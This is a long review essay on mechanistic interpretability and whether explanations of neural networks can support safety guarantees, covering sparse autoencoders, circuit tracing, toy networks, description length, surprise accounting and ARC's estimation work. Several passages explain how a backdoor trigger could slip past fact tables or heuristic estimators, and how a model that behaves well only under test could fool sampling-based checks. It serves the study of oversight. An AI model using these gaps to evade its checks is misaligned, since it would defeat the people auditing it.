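Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that inserting one of the best available sparse autoencoders into a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits requires sparse autoencoders at several layers at once, which can make the damage worse. Bushnaq added that a sparse autoencoder with only half or a tenth of a model's features might still raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit.

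Leo Gao replied that the linear score gives "misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but noted that converting to compute is hard to do well, because researchers have to find the right curve relating compute to loss.

The 10% compute figure also doesn't measure the share of GPT-4's features that the dictionary contains. Some of the lost performance could come from inaccurate reconstruction of features in the dictionary, and a degraded GPT-4 may not have the same abilities as a smaller model with the same loss. But if the missing part resembles what models learn late in training, it probably includes some of the advanced abilities that a safety check most needs to cover.

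### Gemma Scope 2

Most published dictionaries for large models cover one layer. Gemma Scope 2, released in December (Google DeepMind, 2025), covers every layer of the open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters, more than ten times as many as the Gemma models themselves have, even counting their base and chat versions separately.

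McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained autoencoders on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream after the MLP. The standard widths are about 16,000 and 262,000 entries, with up to a million at four selected layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so one full set of dictionaries at the larger standard width contains 62 × 3 × 262,144 entries, or about 49 million. Many of these entries overlap. When the researchers tried to join dictionaries from different layers, they repeatedly got several entries for nearly the same concept and had to devise a way to filter out the near-duplicates.

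The release also includes transcoders, which take an MLP's input and predict its output. Transcoders are more useful for tracing circuits than ordinary autoencoders because they describe the computation between two points rather than the activations at one. A cross-layer transcoder covers all of a model's MLP layers together. Its entries can write to every later layer, so its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

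The developers of Gemma Scope 2 made some choices to address problems with earlier dictionaries. For the chat models, they continued training the dictionaries on the models' own answers to real users' prompts. They trained a few dictionaries further with a penalty for changes in the model's predictions as well as errors in its activations, to favor entries that matter for the output. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, they also used a training method known to reduce feature absorption.

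The release provides tools for investigating models rather than a finished catalogue. The announcement recommends the dictionaries with 262,000 entries to most people looking for features connected to a particular behavior, but ruling out a behavior would require considering all the layers.

### Tracing single prompts

In 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method meant to explain how a model produces one particular answer. Researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and draw a graph of which dictionary entries influenced which. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a dictionary with 30 million entries. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, entries for Texas activated first, then combined with entries related to capitals to produce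 "Austin".

Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, the graphs were simplified. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. The prompts also weren't a random sample of what users ask. Researchers tend to choose short prompts with a clear question, so the success rate on long conversations could be much lower.

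The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that when the transcoder replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same only about half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed. The graph then matches the model's output exactly, but some of its nodes are unexplained errors. The researchers also reuse the attention patterns from the original run, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another.

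### Addition on a circle

Researchers have come much closer to a full account of some very small networks. The best-known example is a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can check its answers on all of them. The researchers wanted to know how the network computes those answers.

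It works much like adding hours on a clock, where moving 8 hours and then 7 hours from 12 ends at 3:

1. The network places each number on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so it has five circles on which the numbers appear in different orders.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two positions on each circle. They use the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine. This adds the two angles, and going past the end of the circle takes care of the remainder.
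3. The final weights give every possible answer c a score that is roughly the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five circles. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

One circle would not separate the answers well. If c is wrong by 8, the circle with k = 14 still gives 0.998, almost the 1 it gives for the correct answer. The other four circles give −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418, so the total for all five is 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

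Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights and activations, then tested it with ablations. The formula in the last step explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and about 85% of the 512 MLP neurons closely fitted the expected combinations of sines and cosines on a single circle. No one has explained nearly as much of a language model. However, Nanda and colleagues described which functions the MLP computes more fully than how its ReLU neurons compute them.

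### Other networks and other algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later found that small changes to the architecture or training settings could lead a network trained on the same task to learn a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza. This kind of network takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b on the circle, instead of multiplying sines and cosines to add the angles. The line through the center and the midpoint is enough to work out the sum.

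A weakness of the Pizza algorithm makes it possible to tell the two apart. If a and b are on opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is at the center and gives no direction, so the network has to rely on its other circles. Its scores therefore depend on the difference between a and b as well as their sum. Some networks ran both algorithms in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures. All of them could get the right answers, so a developer who explained one network and then retrained it couldn't assume the explanation still held.

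In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the original account to other operations, such as combining two successive rearrangements of five objects into one. They argued that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Their evidence included ablations and a close match between the weights and the theory.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined similar networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort rearrangements into classes, for example by where a particular object ends up, and argued that the networks combine this information without multiplying matrices. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed, which they described in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They also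 tried to turn the explanations into guarantees about the networks' accuracy, but couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation.

These networks have one hidden layer and compute a function that mathematicians understand completely. The researchers knew the right answer for every input, but an incomplete explanation still passed their tests. The same kinds of test provide the main evidence for circuits in language models, and nobody has a mathematical theory to compare those circuits with.

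### Fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of even smaller networks, all with fewer than 1,500 parameters. The task for one group is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which process the list one number at a time and update a small set of hidden values after each one.

A network with 16 hidden values that reads ten numbers has 432 weights: 16 for the input, 256 for updating the hidden values and 160 for the output. They would fit on a single printed page. The researchers could explain versions with 10 and 32 weights fairly well, but could only partly explain the one with 432.

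The modular-addition transformer has over 200,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the 432-parameter network, but researchers understand it better. Its task has an exact mathematical structure that most of its neurons follow. The smaller network has learned an approximate solution that works most of the time, and there may be no neat algorithm behind it. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Success on tasks with strong mathematical structure may also be weak evidence about language models, which learn many approximate rules too.

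The center also sets a demanding standard for explanations, which must predict a network's accuracy more efficiently than running the network on random inputs does.

### Networks trained to be readable

OpenAI has also tried training networks to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a computation over many neurons.

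One task was to close quoted text in Python with the right mark, since Python accepts single or double quotes but the two ends must match. The circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One detects quotation marks of either kind, and the other distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the model's prediction.

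The researchers tested such circuits by fixing every other part of the network at its average activation over the training text and checking that the model could still do the task. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar loss. This is strong evidence that the training method makes some behaviors easier to explain.

This work is weaker evidence about whole networks, because the researchers chose the tasks, and neurons or connections picked at random from the rest of the model are generally much harder to interpret. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. A developer who deployed only readable models would currently have to accept far less capable ones.

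### How much of a leading model researchers understand

In October 2026, Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable led to a public argument about how far the field had come. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and he put researchers' understanding of leading models at less than 0.01%. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

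Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right because they describe different things. Cammarata's figure is the estimated share of neuron poles in one open model that have one main job. Someone could know every neuron's main job without knowing how the network computes it or what thousands of neurons do together on a given input. Hilton's figure covers the inner workings as a whole, which have no agreed unit of measurement, so it is better read as a rough judgment than a measurement.

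Counting parameters gives a crude check on that judgment. If a leading model has 300 billion parameters, 0.01% of them would be 30 million, over 100 times the size of the modular-addition transformer, one of the most thoroughly explained networks. By that standard, Hilton's figure doesn't look too pessimistic. Counting parameters understates progress when researchers explain a general mechanism that recurs throughout a model, but they would have to account for the rest of the model too before claiming that none of its mechanisms does something forbidden.

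## Whether a network can be explained more briefly than by its own weights

If a network had a description much shorter than its weights, counting parameters would greatly overstate the work of reverse engineering it. The standard measure of the shortest description is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Writing "01" a million times takes two million characters, but a one-line program can print them. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than a record of two million coin flips could output that record.

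A counting argument shows why few strings can be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Programs are also strings of bits, and only 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 of them are shorter than n − 10 bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in a million has one more than 20 bits shorter. Switching to another programming language changes these program lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

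### Trained weights are not random

Trained networks may still be compressible, because training doesn't pick weights at random. Anyone with the modular-addition transformer's training code and random seed could regenerate its weights, and the code would probably fit in a few kilobytes. The weights therefore have a very low Kolmogorov complexity. But a short description isn't necessarily an explanation, since someone who had only the training code would know nothing about the circles and cosines inside the network.

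This trick doesn't shorten the description of a language model, because the program would have to contain the training text, which is much larger than the weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters. Its weights take up about 32 gigabytes and its training text about 7 terabytes.

No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers have to estimate it. Bakhtiarifard and Wilson (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, rounded networks' weights to a small set of values and estimated the complexity of the result. The estimate fell as the networks learned and rose when they overfitted their training data. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) also describes trained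 models as substantially redundant. These results are good evidence that trained weights have structure, but they can't show how much shorter a cleverer description would be.

### How many facts fit in a model

Stored facts are the part of a model least likely to have a much shorter description, since a model can't work out somebody's birthday from general principles. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can hold by training models on invented biographies. Each biography gave a randomly chosen birth date (from 67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), major (100) and employer (263), which together contain about 47 bits of information per person.

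Models that had seen each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their architecture. With 100 exposures, GPT-2 models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each lost none of the facts, so facts can account for a quarter of the bits in an 8-bit weight file.

Morris and colleagues used random strings of tokens instead, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the size of the weights but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a different setup and got about 0.8, so there is no universal constant. For a model with a trillion parameters, the measurements give:

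| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random data, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 100 gigabytes |
| Facts seen 100 times, Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 | 125 gigabytes |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 250 gigabytes |
| Random strings, Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes |

The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored as 16-bit numbers, would take up 2,000 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold the five biographical facts for about 43 billion people, not counting their names. A trillion parameters is a realistic size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the sizes of leading models from how many obscure facts they could recall, and got about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of three.

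The table lists capacities, and a real model may hold fewer useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed each token of useful text with seven tokens of junk, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then increasingly learned general patterns instead.

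### The case against a short explanation

In the AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the goal of reverse engineering contradicts itself. Researchers want an account of a model with terabytes of weights to be both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could fit the model's behavior into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, developers probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. A summary of only the main features would also omit the edge cases, where many of the risks are.

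This is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation, but few supporters of reverse engineering expect one. Rao (2025) makes a more general argument in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, using Kolmogorov complexity. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. If K(g) is smaller than K(f), g must be wrong about at least one input, because if g matched f everywhere, the shorter program for g would also compute f.

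The theorem is correct, but K(f) can be much smaller than the weight file. If a modular-addition network gets every sum right, one line of code computes the same answers, however many weights the network has. The theorem also doesn't guarantee more than one error, and that error might be harmless.

Rao claims a stronger result for random functions, which give an independent random yes or no for each input. According to Rao, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right as stated, because an explanation could store three quarters of the table, answer "no" to everything else, and be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. Rao's counting argument works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. A random function is a poor model of a network's general skills, though it may be a fair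 model of its stored facts.

### Processes with no shortcut

Even a process with a short description can be hard to predict. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to carry out every step. His usual examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next color from its own color and those of its two neighbors. The rule is only eight bits long, but Wolfram believes that for some rules nobody can find the millionth row without computing the rows before it. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he connects this phenomenon to machine learning and concludes that some of machine learning's successes may resist explanation.

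Irreducible processes can still obey simple laws. In all of these automata, a cell affects only itself and its neighbors at each step, so a change in one cell can't reach another cell 100 places away in fewer than 100 steps. This follows from the form of the rule, and one can see it without computing any rows. Irreducibility therefore doesn't rule out safety claims about what can influence what.

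### Long explanations that people can search

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the worry that explanations of complex systems become too complex to use. Potts argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

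The comparison with biology is a good reason to keep trying. Researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat an experiment exactly, which biologists can't do with an animal. But biologists make useful discoveries without a complete account of any animal, so the comparison supports partial understanding more than complete understanding. Potts also concedes that interpretability has no clear success story in safety yet. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behavior, and as far as the public knows, fixing it didn't require identifying a circuit.

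Another reply is that the explanation will be long, but researchers could use it like an encyclopedia, looking up only the part that bears on their question. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay in favor of complete reverse engineering, rejects this reply. Being certain of an answer about one part also requires knowing that no hidden structure elsewhere would invalidate it, and this takes the detail of the whole model. Arguments that stop short of proof also have practical problems. For example, when researchers remove one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate, which hides what the removed part did.

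The objection is right about certainty, but a person doesn't have to do all the checking. A computer that reads a gigabyte per second can read 250 gigabytes in about four minutes, so length alone doesn't prevent a universal claim if a program can judge each entry separately. The check becomes much harder if a person has to judge the entries. It also becomes much harder if the answer depends on how entries combine, since the 49 million entries in one full set of Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries form about 1.2 quadrillion pairs.

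### Putting the facts in a table

If most of a model's parameters store facts, researchers could summarize those facts as a table and concentrate on a smaller general mechanism. Li's results suggest that developers are fitting more skill into each parameter, but not more facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew about as many obscure facts as older ones of the same size. But in a smaller set of models, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test that depends heavily on reasoning, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a fixed size.

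The general mechanism could still be very long. Li notes that a model with 7 billion parameters can now match a 2023 model ten times its size on some standard tests. At 16 bits per parameter, even the smaller model takes up 14 gigabytes.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They traced the lookup to about 50,000 neurons in five MLP layers, but couldn't explain how those neurons perform it. They concluded that a task of pure memorization may have no better explanation than a table of the memorized facts. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help much in predicting another player's team, so the intermediate steps have no general concept to represent. One neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other numbers for everyone else, and the network adds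 up the outputs of many such neurons to get the right answer.

Many tasks require both a rule and memorized exceptions. Adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, but a model has to memorize irregular plurals such as "children". An explanation of the rule would be short and useful, but a complete explanation would have to include every exception.

Researchers can easily write down the table when they know what to ask. A list of 1,500 athletes and their sports would fit in perhaps 30 kilobytes. But the table would cover only inputs that somebody had tried, so it could miss a backdoor. Like a fact, a backdoor pairs a particular input with a particular output. A trigger of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains about 78 bits of information. At 2 bits per parameter, that is the capacity of 39 parameters in a network with a trillion. Researchers who set the facts aside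 as harmless could easily set the backdoor aside too.

Developers might avoid this by writing the table themselves. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to construct MLP layers that store chosen facts without retraining. Developers would know what such a layer contained, but they would also have to stop the rest of the model from memorizing things.

### Explaining only what a question needs

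An explanation can also be short because it answers only one question. Rao shows this for explanations that only have to be accurate near one input. If a function's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, then it stays within δ of its value at that input for any point within a distance of δ/L, so a single number is enough to describe it there. Rao claims that the function also has a very short description over larger neighborhoods, but the proof leaves out the space needed to store the function's values there.

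Safety questions usually cover many inputs, so researchers have to narrow the explanation by ignoring parts of the network instead. In the small network for absolute values, for example, checking the rule about x₃ required only two of the six neurons. In a transformer, most parts write to the same residual stream, so a researcher who ignores a part needs a limit on what it could contribute.

Suppose the parts a researcher understands always leave the score for a forbidden output at least 2 below the level that would produce it. If there are 1,000 other parts and each can raise the score by at most 0.001, together they can raise it by at most 1, so the model can't produce the output, whatever those parts do. With a million such parts, the limit is 1,000, which is too high to rule out the output.

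### Safety claims about an incompressible network

If the shortest description of a model runs to hundreds of gigabytes, any summary that predicts its output on every input would be too long for a person to read. Researchers could still show that a particular structure exists in the model, since that doesn't require a full description. They might also be able to prove limits on what one part can do to another, as long as the proof doesn't depend on the contents of every part.

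Claims about general tendencies, such as how honest a model usually is with ordinary users, could also hold, since rare exceptions barely change an average. Hendrycks and Hiscott favor studying models at this level, through patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without tracking every molecule. But their point about edge cases applies to these patterns too.

A universal claim, such as that the model never deceives anyone, is much harder to establish. Researchers would need either an automated test for every part of the model, including the stored facts, or a limit that holds whatever those facts are.

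## Measuring how much an explanation leaves unexplained

Some incomplete descriptions of a model are better than others, even if no short description is complete. The loss after replacement, which Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4, is a poor way to compare them because it doesn't account for length. A copy of the network's weights would get a perfect score. Three other criteria include a penalty for length, so adding detail improves the score only if it explains enough of the network to offset the added length.

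### The bits needed to send a model's activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, score a sparse autoencoder by imagining sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender first sends the dictionary, then lists which entries are active for each token and how strongly. The friend adds up those entries' directions to get an approximate copy of the activations. The description length is the total number of bits sent. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description length is best.

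The sender only has to send the dictionary once, so with enough text nearly all the bits go into the lists. An upper limit on their length is roughly:

bits per token = L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

L₀ is the average number of active entries on a token, B is the number of bits used for each entry's strength, and D is the number of entries in the dictionary. Picking out one entry from D takes log₂ D bits, just as three bits can pick out one of eight. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of sending the activations of one layer of GPT-2, with B = 7:

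| What the sender uses | Numbers sent per token | Dictionary entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| A public autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The last dictionary is as sparse as possible, but it is only a lookup table, and picking out one of its entries takes 1,999 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 bits for this row, apparently because it multiplies 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7. The autoencoder has the shortest description either way.) The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, which reproduces only 93% of the variance while the other two methods are exact. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which for the autoencoder is about 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. The lookup table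 has about 10⁶⁰² entries, too many ever to send.

The formula shows why the largest dictionary isn't the best one. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary would add one bit for every active entry, so it would shorten the description only if the average number of active entries fell from 65 to about 62. A sparsity score would improve with any reduction in that number.

To find the dictionary size that gives the shortest description, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries had entries for small fragments of digits and needed many of them for each image. The widest had entries that looked like entire digits from the training set. The description was shortest at intermediate sizes, where the entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This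 is encouraging because a person would probably choose strokes too, but these autoencoders were describing images rather than the inside of a network.

Description length also provides a rule for when to split a dictionary entry. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. A dictionary could have one entry for each feature, or three entries, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-entry dictionary always has fewer active entries on average, so a sparsity penalty favors it. But if A and B occur independently, encoding which entries are active takes 0.938 bits per token with two entries and 0.954 with three, so splitting is worse. If A and B occur together on 9% of tokens, the three entries need only 0.598 bits, so splitting is better.

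This rule depends on the analysis data rather than on the model. If nearly everything blue in that data were also square, the shortest description would have an entry for blue squares, even if the model's later layers read color and shape separately. A dictionary could therefore have the best possible score and still list the wrong parts.

### Surprise accounting

Another criterion starts from something a network does and asks how surprising it still is to someone who has the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed it in 2024:

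total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The first term counts the choices an explanation has to specify, and the second counts what the explanation leaves to chance.

The center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half of the circuit combines all eight inputs into one value, the bottom half does the same with different gates, and a final gate combines the two values. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, even though it looks random.

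| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin flip. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits. Specifying that gate adds one bit to the explanation.

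The next step compares 15 pairs of corresponding connections in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. This makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The step uses 15 bits and saves just over 15, so it is hardly worth making on its own.

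Seven more bits specify the pattern of AND and OR gates and complete the explanation. By De Morgan's laws, which describe how to negate combinations of AND and OR, the bottom half is the negation of the top half. For any input, one half is therefore TRUE, so the output is always TRUE.

An explanation can score best before anyone has tried every input. If someone had run the circuit on only 54 inputs, the 23-bit explanation would have the lowest total of the four. It would also correctly predict the other 202 outputs, which is what a safety check needs from an explanation.

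Description length alone would give a different result, because "always TRUE" is about as short as a description of the outputs can be. Surprise accounting requires the explanation to start from the gates, and "always TRUE" doesn't explain why these particular gates produce those outputs.

A lookup table of memorized facts, such as a list of athletes and their sports, is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. The center suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. In the example, the bottom half was made by negating a random top half, so there was nothing else to find. For a trained network, somebody would have to measure how much optimization the training applied. The totals also depend on what counts as a typical circuit, and nobody has settled what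 a typical language model would be.

### The presumption of independence

The 0.78125 in the third row is an unproved estimate that treats the AND and OR gates as random because, at that stage, nobody has noticed a pattern in them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). The presumption of independence is the rule of treating quantities as unrelated unless someone points out a relationship. Mathematicians use it often. For example, it gives the sensible but unproved estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros.

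Christiano and colleagues want to build a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates this with a sum of 20 digits, one from the square root of each whole number from 101 to 120. With no arguments, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and another that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. With all 20 arguments, the estimate is exact. Designing an estimator that accepts good arguments but not spurious ones is the difficult part, and the 2022 paper leaves it as its main open problem.

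New information can overturn a heuristic argument, but not a proof. Suppose a researcher sees that an early curve detector in an image classifier excites a later neuron, and concludes that the later one also detects curves. This assumes that no "anti-curve" neuron cancels the effect. The assumption is reasonable, and much circuits research relies on similar ones. But a hidden trigger is a relationship that nobody has pointed out, so an estimator would miss it by default. The center proposes searching for structure thoroughly enough to make the conclusion robust.

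### Trying to match random sampling

In 2025 the center adopted a more concrete goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that predicts a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, in about the same computing time. The estimator is given an explanation of the network that can be about as long as the weights. Because the explanation could just contain the average, the estimator has to use the same explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions. In a stricter version, finding the explanation must also take no longer than training the network.

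The estimator has to be "mechanistic", which the Alignment Research Center describes informally as never assuming that unseen cases resemble those already examined. Suppose a network takes n yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate its average output as 1. The center explains that a mechanistic estimator whose default guess is 0 would instead return 100/2ⁿ, unless it had an explanation of why the network outputs 1. A model that behaves well only during tests would mislead the sampling method but not, in principle, the mechanistic one.

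The best results so far come from the 2026 algorithm for random MLPs by Wu and colleagues. It tracks statistics called cumulants from layer to layer, the lowest orders of which are averages and covariances. The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers, a version for polynomial activation functions reaches a sufficiently small target error about n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of neurons per layer. In experiments on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, those with two hidden layers showed the algorithm to be around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling, and those with four showed it to be 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

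Depth remains a problem. The center started a public contest on random networks, and the networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons each. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, contestant jamesrahenry (2026) reports that methods based on running the network still performed best. One team reduced the error of a standard version of cumulant propagation by 77% with very little computation. The team's method still had about eight times the error of a method that runs the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs. Tracking one more order of cumulants in the standard way took about 200 times as much computation as the team's method and was less accurate.

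The second phase, which closed in October 2026, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). These networks should suit cumulant methods better than those in the first phase. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was one eighth in the first phase and one sixty-fourth in the second.

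Trained networks are harder still. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the 2026 result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing step is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. The algorithm keeps only low-order statistics. This is safe for random weights, but training can make particular high-order statistics important. In 2025 the center reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. However, in its 2026 overview the center admits that its researchers don't fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate, and calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag".

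In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the center, describes how far this work is from explaining a real model. Anyone can measure what fraction of randomly generated math problems GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can predict that fraction by analyzing how the model works. Christiano thinks such behavior very likely has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding it is not much harder than training the model. Christiano gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

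### Compact proofs

Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps them prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers ran each model on all of them and found an average accuracy of 99.92%.

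All the models work in much the same way. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of one in its value, and copies whatever it attends to. For example, a 42 gets about 12 times as much attention as a 40 in the same input.

A proof in this study is a calculation on the weights that gives a lower limit on the model's accuracy, together with a mathematical argument that the calculation is valid for any weights. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Where they had no explanation for part of the model, they had to assume that it did whatever would hurt accuracy most. They tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

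| Strategy | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat the smaller numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up effects | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on a theorem about this architecture. The theorem shows that a model is right about an input if it is right about the simpler inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. Checking only these simpler inputs makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

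The third strategy uses the explanation of the attention head. Since small numbers get little attention, the researchers assumed the worst case for all of them together instead of checking each one.

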